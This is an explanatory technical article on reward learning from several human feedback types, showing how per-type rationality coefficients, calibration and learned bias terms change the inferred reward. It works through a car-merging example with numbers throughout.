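# Combining conflicting feedback types in one reward learner: weighting, sequencing and discounting

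## Feedback types, a shared reward and what happens when they conflict

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program infers what a person wants from their behaviour and judgements, instead of following an objective an engineer wrote in advance. Roboticists use it to train robot arms and self-driving cars. Developers of language models use a version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to shape their models' answers. People can give feedback in many forms, and a learner that accepts more than one form needs a rule for how much each counts when the forms conflict.

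An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, passes through a series of states and takes an action in each one. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A language model is also a policy, with words as its actions. A reward function scores behaviour by how much the person wants it, and a trajectory's score is normally the sum of the scores of its steps.

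In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand, and the agent finds a high-scoring policy by trial and error. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), this often goes wrong because success is hard to define formally in many tasks, and because agents find loopholes that earn reward without doing what the designer meant. Reward learning instead estimates the function from feedback. The estimate, usually a trained neural network, is called a reward model.

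A feedback type is a way for people to give the learner information. In a demonstration, the person performs the task. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two trajectories or two answers from a language model. A rating is a score for a single trajectory. A correction changes what the agent is doing, for instance when someone pushes a robot's arm, and a stop ends it. People can also state rules or instructions in words. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, that comparisons are easy to give but carry little information, and that ratings require the person to keep a consistent scale without a reference point.

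Because these weaknesses differ, it makes sense to combine types. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if two sources leave different things about the reward undetermined, and neither is simply more informative than the other, the two together leave less undetermined than either alone. But it also notes that within one fixed environment, most sources seem to leave similar things undetermined.

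### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts nearly all of these forms into one model. It treats feedback as a choice that the person makes, knowingly or not, from a set of options called the choice set, C, and assumes that the person tends to choose what the reward function scores highly. A grounding function, ψ, maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories, because the reward function can score only behaviour, not a sentence or a button press.

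Switching a robot off shows why the translation matters. Leaving the off button alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete, while pressing it stands for the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. Pressing the button is therefore evidence that standing still scores higher than carrying on.

| Feedback type | What the person chooses from | What the choice stands for |
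|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two trajectories on show | the chosen trajectory |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have performed | the trajectory the person performed |
| Correction | every push the person could have given | the robot's trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Stop | pressing the off switch, or doing nothing | the trajectory so far and then standing still, or the robot's full trajectory |
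| Instruction | every instruction the person could have given | any trajectory that obeys it, all equally likely |

Ratings fit this framework less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which describes six feedback types in these terms, maps a rated trajectory to itself whatever its score, so the score needs a separate likelihood.

The probability that the person picks option c, if r is the true reward function, is

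P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. This probability is the likelihood of the feedback. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option takes all the probability. Psychologists and economists have long used the same formula for human choice, and the literature calls a person who fits it Boltzmann-rational.

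In an appendix to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon and colleagues justify the formula. Suppose the person settles for good enough and on average falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. The one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further assumptions, is given by the formula above. Each ε corresponds to a single β, and a larger ε gives a lower β. β can therefore express how far short the person falls, but not a tendency to err in a particular direction for reasons unrelated to the reward. This limitation causes much of the trouble with conflicting feedback.

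### Comparisons and demonstrations as special cases

For a comparison, the choice set contains two trajectories, ξ₁ and ξ₂. The formula becomes exp(β r(ξ₁)) divided by the sum of exp(β r(ξ₁)) and exp(β r(ξ₂)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(β r(ξ₁)) leaves

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, and it is the usual starting point for learning from comparisons. For a given β, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories. If the better trajectory's reward is higher by 1, the person picks it about 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

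For a demonstration, the choice set is Ξ, the set of all trajectories the person could have performed:

P(ξ_D | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ)), with the sum over every ξ in Ξ.

That sum is usually far too long to compute, so researchers approximate it or treat the demonstration as a series of smaller choices. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the second approach in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They multiply the probabilities of the actions the person took at each step of the trajectory, and they replace r with the total reward the person could expect after taking that action.

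A demonstration ranks one trajectory above all its alternatives, while a comparison ranks it above only one. In simulations, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations left the smallest range of possible reward functions when there were five pieces of feedback of each type. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range because they can rank any pair of trajectories, including ones that no sensible demonstrator would perform.

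### Multiplying the likelihoods

Suppose that, once the reward function is fixed, one piece of feedback carries no information about the errors in another. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The probability of all the feedback together is then the product of the separate likelihoods, each with its own β:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r).

The learner multiplies this by its prior, the probability it gave each reward function beforehand, and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, its belief after seeing the feedback. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each data point contributes a term in which β scales the reward differences. A source therefore has more influence if it supplies more data points or has a higher β, even if the designer never chose any weights.

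With a single feedback source, β hardly matters, because doubling β and halving every reward gives the same probabilities. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, leave it out of most of their work for this reason, but they note that it can matter when the training objective contains other terms. When one reward function must account for both demonstrations and comparisons, the ratio of their βs affects how much weight each gets relative to the other.

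The β values for different feedback types can also have different units, which makes them hard to compare. In the simulated feedback for *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several feedback types, β is 5 for comparisons, while for demonstrations it is 10 in grid worlds and 5 elsewhere. But β multiplies the average reward per step for comparisons and the expected total reward for demonstrations, so equal values do not mean equally reliable people.

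When the sources agree, multiplication works well. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must trade efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They use the limiting case of very high β, in which feedback rules candidates out entirely. Starting from 1,371 candidate weightings, they apply a hand-written reward that works in two training set-ups, then one improved trajectory, then one comparison. Every remaining weighting produces the correct motion in all four set-ups considered. However, all the feedback comes from one assumed true reward, so no conflict could arise.

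### The merging example

Suppose a driver is teaching a car to merge onto a motorway. The learner has two candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of one half. Under "fast", a fast merge into a small gap is worth 1 and a cautious merge is worth 0. Under "cautious", the values are reversed. The driver demonstrates six merges, all fast, then judges four pairs of recorded merges and prefers the cautious one each time. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that every demonstration is a choice between the same two manoeuvres.

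If "fast" is true, the driver demonstrates a fast merge with probability exp(β_D) / (exp(β_D) + 1), where β_D is the coefficient for demonstrations. If "cautious" is true, the probability is 1 / (exp(β_D) + 1). The ratio is exp(β_D), so each demonstration adds β_D to the log odds for "fast". By the same reasoning each comparison subtracts β_P, the coefficient for comparisons (P for preference). Altogether:

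log odds for "fast" = 6β_D − 4β_P.

With both coefficients at 1, the log odds are 2 and the learner gives "fast" a probability of 88%. If β_D is 0.5 instead, the log odds are −1 and the probability drops to 27%. The car's behaviour therefore depends on β_D, which the driver did not supply.

The 88% figure also doesn't show how strongly the sources disagree. The learner would be 99.8% sure of "fast" from the demonstrations alone and 98% sure of "cautious" from the comparisons alone. The two sources conflict, meaning that they point to incompatible reward functions when each is interpreted through its assumed model. Such a conflict is often a symptom of misspecification, where the assumed model of how feedback arises is wrong.

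*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) explains that when sources conflict, every candidate reward makes one of them very improbable, so the product of their likelihoods is low everywhere. Rescaling then turns these small numbers into a confident belief that is likely to be "garbage". In the merging example, the ten answers have a probability of about 0.0008 under "fast" and 0.0001 under "cautious". If all ten had favoured "fast", their probability under that reward would have been 0.044. The rescaled posterior keeps only the ratio between the candidates, so it doesn't show that neither fits well.

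### Why sources disagree

One cause of conflict is random noise. People misjudge distances, press the wrong key or lose concentration, and the formula allows for this. With β at 1, about 27% of choices should go against the reward, so four contrary answers out of ten are not unusual. If these errors are independent, more data averages them out, and multiplying likelihoods is correct.

In the merging example, the four contrary answers fall on exactly the four comparisons, which is unusual because only one of the 210 ways to place four answers among ten does this. When the two βs are equal, the product does not depend on the placement, so it would give the same 88% if the contrary answers were scattered across both sources. A person looking at the data would immediately suspect that the demonstrations and comparisons differ in some way.

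That something may be a systematic bias, an error that consistently goes in the same direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who plans only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because the better one is too many steps away to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than the distant one. Across the simulated environments, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more harm than the irrationalities did when the learner modeled them correctly.

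Comparisons have their own biases. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite the "Linda problem", in which most people judge it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller at all. They observe that a fixed β treats such mistakes as uniform random noise.

Suppose the driver wants caution but, while driving, attends only to the next few seconds. The six demonstrations all reflect this habit, so they are not independent evidence, and collecting more makes the inference worse. With sixty demonstrations and forty comparisons in the same proportions, the odds for the wrong reward rise from about 7 to 1 to nearly 500 million to 1. Lowering β_D gives the demonstrations less weight, but each fast merge still counts as evidence for "fast" as long as β_D is above zero.

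A mistake about the choice set can do similar damage. If traffic was so dense that no patient merge was possible, the driver had only one option, and the six demonstrations should add nothing to the log odds. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the learner mistakes the person's feedback for the worst available option and updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

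How accurate the human model needs to be depends on the assumptions made. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small, adversarially chosen biases in the human model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. If those conditions hold, improving the human model is worthwhile even if it remains imperfect.

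Finally, a source may measure something other than what the learner is meant to learn. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, ran something close to a real version of the merging example. Fifteen students drove a simulator, and at a later session rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles, one of which was their own, though they weren't told this. Nine preferred another style to their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive. The demonstrations and the later ratings can both be accurate, because the first recorded how these people drive and the second how they want to be driven.

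The study is small, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one task, participants on average preferred a more aggressive driving style than their own. Basu and colleagues also found that between 46% and 67% of participants, depending on the task, failed to identify their own style, so part of the gap may come from participants misjudging how they drive.

People comparing two clips may also answer a different question from the one intended. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it; in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The standard model adds up the reward within each clip, so it predicts a preference for the first, where the car has not yet lost anything. Most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge how far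 each clip departs from the best possible decisions, a quantity called regret. In their data from human participants, a regret model predicted the answers better than summed reward did. A single reward function still underlies these answers, and the learner can recover it with the right likelihood, but collecting more answers would not help if the likelihood were wrong.

The feedback alone often doesn't show which cause is at work. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may sincerely want to eat better but give in to temptation. What she says and eats is the same in both cases. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) show in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that the same difficulty arises with demonstrations alone. If a person carries a cup past a laptop at widely varying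 distances, the learner cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or was busy keeping the cup upright.

When feedback sources conflict, designers can give each source its own noise level or a bias term, which is a parameter for systematic error. They can also temper a source they distrust by raising its likelihood to a power below 1, or keep it from influencing chosen parameters. Some use the sources in sequence, while others train on all of them jointly. A more cautious learner responds to conflict by becoming less certain about the reward or by asking the person.

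## A separate rationality coefficient for each feedback type

The most direct way to give one feedback type less weight than another is to give each type its own β. In the merging example, the log odds for "fast" are 6β_D − 4β_P. With β_P at 1, lowering β_D from 1 to 0.5 reduced the probability of "fast" from 88% to 27%. A β_D of 0.5 corresponds to a driver who demonstrates the better merge 62% of the time instead of 73%. "Fast" and "cautious" are equally likely when β_D is two-thirds of β_P, because there are six demonstrations and only four comparisons. Doubling both coefficients, to β_D = 1 and β_P = 2, strengthens the belief in "cautious" and lowers the probability of "fast" from 27% to 12%.

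Unlike an arbitrary weight, a value of β implies how often a person will choose a lower-reward option and how quickly such choices become rarer as the gap in reward grows, so researchers can measure it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work mostly left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every feedback type. They measured β separately for each type and tested whether the learned rewards improved.

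### Fitting β to calibration data

The method starts with calibration data, which is feedback that a person gives for a reward function the experimenters already know. Since the reward is known, β is the only unknown left in the likelihood. The fitted value, β̂, is the one that makes the person's choices most probable:

β̂ = the β that maximises Σ [ β · r(ψ(c)) − log Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))) ],

where the outer sum runs over the calibration choices c and the inner sum over the options c′ that were available each time. For comparisons and stops, setting the derivative to zero gives a simple condition: at β̂, the reward that the person's choices actually earned equals the reward the model expects them to earn. Someone who earns little more than random choices would gets a β̂ near zero.

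Suppose we tell the driver that a cautious merge earns one point and a fast merge none. If 12 of 20 demonstrations are cautious, β̂_D is ln(12/8), or about 0.4. If 18 of 20 comparisons favour the cautious merge, β̂_P is ln(18/2), or about 2.2. With these values, the original six demonstrations and four comparisons give "fast" a probability of 0.2%. But twenty two-way choices give only an imprecise estimate of β. A rough 95% interval for β_D runs from −0.5 to 1.3, and at the upper end the probability of "fast" would rise to 27%.

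In the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, a demonstration contains more information than this because they treat every move in it as a separate choice. They model a stop as a choice among all the moments when the person could have ended the trajectory. They calibrated with four randomly chosen reward functions and five responses to each. On simulated feedback, the average error in β̂ was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three types.

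### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues prove three propositions that explain why setting β̂ too high is worse than setting it too low. If the person never makes a mistake, every choice has the highest true reward available, and the true reward function is among the best-fitting candidates whatever β̂ the learner uses. An underestimate then makes the learner less certain than it could be, but does not make it favour a wrong reward function over the true one.

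At β̂ = 0, the learner keeps its prior whatever the feedback. As β̂ rises, the posterior concentrates on fewer reward functions. In the limit of infinite β̂, a single choice rules out every reward function under which a different option would have been better.

This confidence is harmful when the person does make a mistake. If the mistake cost an amount Δ of true reward, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−β̂ · Δ), which shrinks exponentially as β̂ grows. For example, if a driver wants caution but demonstrates a fast merge, the model gives that demonstration a probability under "cautious" of 27% when β̂ is 1 and 0.7% when β̂ is 5. Six such demonstrations have probabilities of about 0.0004 and 10⁻¹³, respectively. A learner with the higher β̂ would need a great deal of correct feedback to recover.

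*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for a different algorithm that learns from demonstrations. Its tests used gridworlds (simple maps of square cells) and four levels of β, from random to expert behaviour. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a β somewhat lower than the true one.

However, the propositions concern one feedback type at a time, and "guess low" is not safe advice for a mixture. Suppose the true values are 0.5 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so that "fast" should get 27%. If the designer sets β_P to 0.5 as well, the log odds become 3 − 2 = 1 and "fast" rises to 73%. Underestimating one source's coefficient has the same effect on the balance as overestimating the other's. If the designer instead halves both coefficients, "fast" gets 38%, which is less certain than it should be but correctly below 50%.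 A cautious designer therefore has to lower the coefficients in proportion, which requires knowing their ratio.

### Fitted, default and oracle learners in simulation

Most of the experiments used ten-by-ten gridworlds. Every cell except the goal in the bottom-right corner had one of four colours, and a reward function assigned a value to each colour. Ghosal and colleagues limited the possible reward functions to a grid of 1,000 candidates so they could compute the posterior exactly. After calibration, the learner received five pieces of feedback and planned a route using the average reward function under its posterior. The main measure was regret, the share of achievable reward that this route missed, scaled so that the best route scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

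They compared three learners. The "fitted" learner used β̂ from the calibration data, the "default" learner assumed β = 1, and the "oracle" used the true value. For demonstrations, comparisons and stops, the fitted learner did much better than the default when the simulated person was very noisy, and about as well as the oracle. When the true β was above 1, and the default therefore too low, the default learner's regret was barely higher than the others'.

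In one exception to this asymmetry, underestimating β increased the error when Ghosal and colleagues compared the learned colour values with the true ones, instead of measuring how good the resulting route was. Two reward functions can assign different values and still recommend the same route. An underestimate may therefore do little harm in the training environment but more in a new one, where the different values lead to different routes.

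So far the simulated people had made only random errors of the kind β describes. Ghosal and colleagues then gave them three systematic biases. People with the myopia bias discounted future rewards too steeply. Those with the extremal bias focused on the most intense moment of a trajectory and neglected the rest. Those with the optimism bias overestimated the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones when the bias was reversed. In each case the person chose according to the distorted values with a β of 1. The oracle now modeled the exact bias.

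Fitting β helped with myopic and extremal demonstrations, but often left a large gap to the oracle. In one test where the simulated person had both biases, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for the oracle, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons, but the improvement for myopic stops was slight and not significant. In a three-lane driving simulator, fitting improved on the default for myopia and the extremal bias.

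Part of this benefit may come simply from using a lower coefficient. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default from 1 to 0.5 for myopic demonstrations, most of its disadvantage disappeared, and when they raised it to 5, the disadvantage grew. A biased person looks noisy to a learner that does not model the bias, so the fitted β̂ tends to be low. A low β̂ limits the damage by making the learner more cautious, but correcting the direction of the error requires a separate parameter for the bias.

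Fitting β did not help with the optimism bias, and regret rose as the bias got stronger. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best-fitting β for every candidate reward function. These values were nearly constant under myopia but varied a lot under optimism, so a β̂ measured on the calibration rewards did not transfer to a new reward. At the strongest settings, no combination of reward function and noise level explained the optimist's behaviour well. All the candidates fitted about equally badly, so the learner had no basis for identifying the true one.

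A close fit to behaviour doesn't guarantee good reward inference either. For an extremely myopic person, who valued each step at a tenth of the one before, β̂ was stable across rewards and the model matched the behaviour closely. The fitted learner still did worse than the oracle because many reward functions matched the behaviour equally closely. A designer who checks only whether the fitted model predicts people's choices would miss this failure.

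### Which feedback to ask for

In active learning, the learner chooses its next question. Ghosal and colleagues had it choose the demonstration, comparison or stop query with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected reduction in the entropy of its posterior. The learner therefore uses β both to select a question and to interpret the answer.

To separate β's role in selecting questions from its role in interpreting answers, they simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Some learners had the correct values for both steps, some for only one, and some assumed 1 throughout. The values used for selecting questions were particularly important. A learner that assumes equal reliability keeps requesting demonstrations from someone who gives them almost at random. If it asks for a comparison, assuming a β of 1 instead of 10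 wastes some information but does not mislead it much.

In another case, the learner assumed a β of 10 for every feedback type, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Even with the wrong values, the learner mostly asked for demonstrations, which were now the most reliable type. Most of the harm came from interpreting the answers with far too much confidence.

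In these experiments, when a person is equally rational in all three feedback types, demonstrations are the most informative at high β, but comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at low β. The low-β result is somewhat surprising, because a demonstration selects one trajectory from all possible ones, so one might expect demonstrations to be the most informative at every β.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the reversal with a small model. Each candidate reward function has a few extreme options, which are very good if it is true and very bad if its opposite is true. It also has many conservative options, whose value differs little between the two cases. An extreme choice therefore reveals much more about the reward than a conservative one.

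Suppose there are two candidate rewards and two extreme options, worth plus or minus 1, and each extreme option has ten conservative counterparts worth plus or minus 0.2. At a β of 5, a person who is free to choose any option picks the best extreme one about 83% of the time. At a β of 0.1, they choose almost at random and pick a conservative option about 91% of the time. Asking them to compare only the two extreme options removes the conservative ones, so even a noisy answer is a choice between the options whose values differ most.

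Comparisons also have a drawback. If the reward could vary in many ways, the learner has to guess which pair to show and may pick one the person is indifferent between, whereas a demonstration lets the person choose what to reveal. In the small model with only one relevant difference, comparisons are always better than demonstrations. With more differences, which type is better can depend on β, and in the example that Ghosal and colleagues plot, the switch comes at a β of around 1. They conclude that always collecting demonstrations first and comparisons later will not suit everyone.

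### The study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested fitting with seven participants aged 21 to 58, who used the same kind of gridworld. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth. For each of five reward functions, participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons.

The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The game ran at six steps per second, and if a participant did not press a key in time, the agent kept sliding in its last direction. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see both routes and the number of steps spent on each colour. To test each reward function, the researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on the other four.

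Fitting the rationality coefficient significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), where participants made few mistakes and the default coefficient worked well. The benefit was clearest when the learner actively chose between the two feedback types (p = 0.0001).

This is evidence that measuring β for each type helps when the types differ a lot in difficulty. It doesn't show that demonstrations are generally less reliable, because the interface created the difference. The averages pool 35 trials from only seven people, and trials from the same person are not independent.

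### Whether a person can adopt a known reward

Giving people a known reward was easy in this study because the reward was a list of points. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure assumes one can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. They cite driving simulator work where this kind of calibration succeeded, but expect it to be difficult elsewhere.

People may not put their own wishes aside during calibration. A driver who is told to earn points for cautious merges may still merge fast out of impatience, which the calibration would count as noise, making the fitted β_D too low. If the driver instead merges fast because they attend only to the next few seconds, a score on the screen may correct the habit during calibration only. The fitted β_D would then be too high for ordinary driving, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too low.

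β can also change with the task. In the user study, the calibration and test tasks differed only in the values of the colours, so a coefficient measured on one could reasonably apply to the other. Nothing comparable supports taking a β from a points game and applying it to someone's judgements of whether a language model's answer is considerate.

When questions have factual answers, researchers can calibrate people without asking them to adopt a reward. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that crowdsourcing platforms usually test workers on "gold-standard" questions whose answers are already known, but that such questions are often unavailable and can be costly. Matters of taste may have no correct answer to test against.

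### Reward scale and β trade off

Without calibration data, the learner has to infer β and the reward function from the same feedback. The likelihood contains only their product, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly produces the same data as someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. *Blind-IGT* (2025), which studies competitive games, states the problem in terms of temperature, the inverse of β. If a reward function and a temperature explain the behaviour, they still explain it when both are multiplied by the same positive number.

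With a single feedback source, the ambiguity is mostly harmless, because rescaling the reward function does not change how it ranks behaviour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still assume a known temperature in their main analysis of learning from demonstrations. They show that if the assumed temperature is wrong, their guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

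With several sources, the learner can fix the scale by convention, for instance by requiring the rewards to have a standard size. Ghosal and colleagues did this in their gridworlds, where the four colour values formed a vector of length 1. Each β then has a definite value relative to that convention, but the ratio between two βs, which sets the balance between the sources, does not depend on it. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) show in *Relatively Rational* that if several people share the same utilities, a learner can recover the ratios of their rationality coefficients from their choices without calibration data.

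### Estimating β without a known reward

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 build on this idea. Shejole and colleagues estimate a coefficient for every crowd worker together with a reward for every item. Coefficients range from 1 for an ideal worker, through 0 for one who answers at random, to −1 for one who deliberately answers wrongly. Their algorithm alternates between updating the coefficients while holding the rewards fixed and updating the rewards while giving more influence to workers with larger coefficients. It regularly rescales the rewards to a standard size so that the rewards and coefficients cannot drift.

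The method improved accuracy only slightly with real workers. On about 250,000 judgements of which of two people looked older, it put 79.21% of pairs in the correct order, against 79.01% for a model that treated all workers alike. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions, which may explain the small gain. On a smaller set of judgements about reading difficulty, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, though an older method reached 70.0%. The advantage became substantial only when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers.

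In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) predict a person's rationality coefficient from traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. They set the effect of one trait in advance, which fixes the scale and makes the reward and the remaining effects identifiable. They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons derived from people's scores in PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. People who were somewhat familiar with language models had higher coefficients than the baseline group, and people who were unsure whether they had used one had lower coefficients.

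Liu and colleagues interpret these differences as differences in rationality. But the model allows only one reward function for everyone, so a group with different tastes would also get a low coefficient, however carefully its members answered. Likewise, if demonstrations and comparisons measure different things, a model with one shared reward will treat the mismatch as noise in one of them.

A designer can use money to fix the scale in measurable units. In an appendix, *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers people who choose between options with known payments. β multiplies the difference in payment as well as the unknown costs, so the learner can estimate β from how strongly choices respond to a change in payment. For example, the designer could offer the driver different sums to accept a slower merge. To put demonstrations on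 the same scale, the designer would have to attach payments to those too.

All these methods assign a person the same coefficient for every question, or at most let it depend on fixed traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, criticises using a single number for each annotator because it stays the same in every context. Horter and colleagues instead set β for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a higher probability gives a lower β.

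Horter and colleagues tested this on simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The resulting language model answered correctly 67.6% of the time. Models trained with a fixed β were correct only about 1.7% of the time, whatever value they chose, because lowering the weight of every label equally leaves the biased majority in place. Their method needs no known reward function but does need some correct answers. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judging model, and tuned the conversion from bias estimates to β on further examples with known answers. The improvement was at most one percentage point where the judging model was close to guessing.

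None of these tests estimated separate coefficients for demonstrations and comparisons, and the merging example shows how estimating them could go wrong when the two conflict. Suppose the learner chooses the reward function and both βs to make the data as probable as possible, with no β below zero. Under "fast", it can fit the six demonstrations perfectly with a very high β_D and treat the four comparisons as coin tosses, for a likelihood of 1/16. Under "cautious", it can fit the comparisons perfectly and treat the six demonstrations as coin tosses, for a likelihood of 1/64. The likelihood is four times higher under "fast" only because the driver gave more demonstrations than comparisons. If the learner also allows negative βs, as Shejole and colleagues do for malicious workers, it can fit the conflicting source perfectly under either reward by treating that source as consistently wrong,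 so the two rewards tie.

With more varied data, the learner could detect random noise from inconsistencies in a source's feedback. But if a driver always merges faster than they would like, their demonstrations are consistent and therefore look highly reliable.

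## A learned bias term for each feedback type

No β of zero or above can describe a driver who wants caution but usually merges fast, because the model always gives the better merge at least half the probability. A bias term can. For a choice between a fast merge and a cautious one, the likelihood becomes

P(fast | r) = σ(β · (r(fast) − r(cautious)) + b),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function already used in the Bradley-Terry model and b is the bias term. A positive b favours fast merges, a negative b favours cautious ones, and b = 0 gives back the original model.

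Raising β makes the driver's choices depend more sharply on the reward, while b moves the point at which the driver is indifferent. If the merges are equally good, the driver picks each one half the time when b is 0, whatever β is, but picks the fast one 88% of the time when b is 2. With β at 1 and b at 2, the cautious merge must be worth two points more than the fast one for the driver to choose it half the time. In the merging example it is worth only one point more even if "cautious" is true, so the driver would still demonstrate a fast merge 73% of the time.

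With these values, the bias term also makes a cautious demonstration stronger evidence than a fast one. A fast demonstration adds only 0.26 to the log odds for "fast", instead of 1. A cautious demonstration would subtract 1.74, because the driver would have acted against the habit. Lowering β_D to 0.26 would discount fast demonstrations by the same amount, but it would discount cautious ones equally.

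If the designer leaves out the bias term, the reward model tends to learn the bias as part of the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a shift in the annotators' condition that raises the probability of preferring one answer from 50% to 53%. This corresponds to a b of about 0.12, so a reward model that fits the shifted choices exactly will rate one of two equally good answers 0.12 higher. Leaving out the bias can also distort β. In a test of AI judges that favoured an answer because of its position on the page, *OSCAR* (2026) found that omitting a strong position bias lowered the fitted sensitivity to quality, the counterpart of β, from 1 to 0.08. Including the bias restored it to 1.

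### Learning the bias together with the reward

The learner fits one reward function r, shared by all feedback types, and a separate bias term b for each type, to make all the feedback together as probable as possible. During training, b for demonstrations rises whenever the driver merges fast more often than the current model predicts, and it stops changing when the predicted number of fast merges equals the observed number. The same prediction errors adjust the reward.

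The designer has to specify in advance which attribute the bias favours. In a comparison between trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂, the added term is b · (δ(ξ₁) − δ(ξ₂)), where δ is 1 for a trajectory with that attribute, such as a fast merge, and 0 otherwise. The term is zero if both merges are fast or both are cautious.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) use this form in *BA-DPO* to train language models, with one bias parameter for each annotator and attribute. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the training loss is convex in the rewards and biases together, so every local minimum is global.

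However, if an annotator chose the answer with the attribute every time the two answers differed in it, the best-fitting bias is infinite. This happens with the driver in the merging example, who merged fast six times out of six. The learner therefore needs either a prior that keeps b small or a value for b from another source.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Suppose the designer sets β to 1 and assumes a bias of 2 towards fast merges in the demonstrations and none in the comparisons. The log odds for "fast" are then 6 × 0.26 − 4, or about −2.4, so the probability of "fast" is 8%. If the designer instead assumes a bias of 2 towards caution in the comparisons and none in the demonstrations, the probability is 99%.

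One way to choose between these models is to compare their marginal likelihoods, the probability of all ten answers averaged over the two candidate rewards. The model with biased demonstrations scores 0.024, the model with biased comparisons 0.022, and the model with no bias about 0.0005. This is strong evidence that at least one source is biased, but the first two scores are too close to tell which. A learner that considers the two bias models equally likely beforehand assigns "fast" a probability of 52%.

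More data of the same kind would not help. Whether "cautious" is true and the demonstrations are biased, or "fast" is true and the comparisons are biased, the driver should demonstrate fast merges 73% of the time and prefer cautious ones in 73% of comparisons. The small gap between 0.024 and 0.022 comes only from the less plausible reward in each model.

Ferrara and colleagues prove a general version of this for annotators. If a constant is added to the reward of every answer with the attribute and subtracted from every annotator's bias, the predicted choices don't change. If enough comparisons link the annotators to each other, their votes determine the differences between their biases but never the average. The same algebra applies to feedback types. In both explanations of the merging data, the bias towards fast merges is 2 higher in the demonstrations than in the comparisons.

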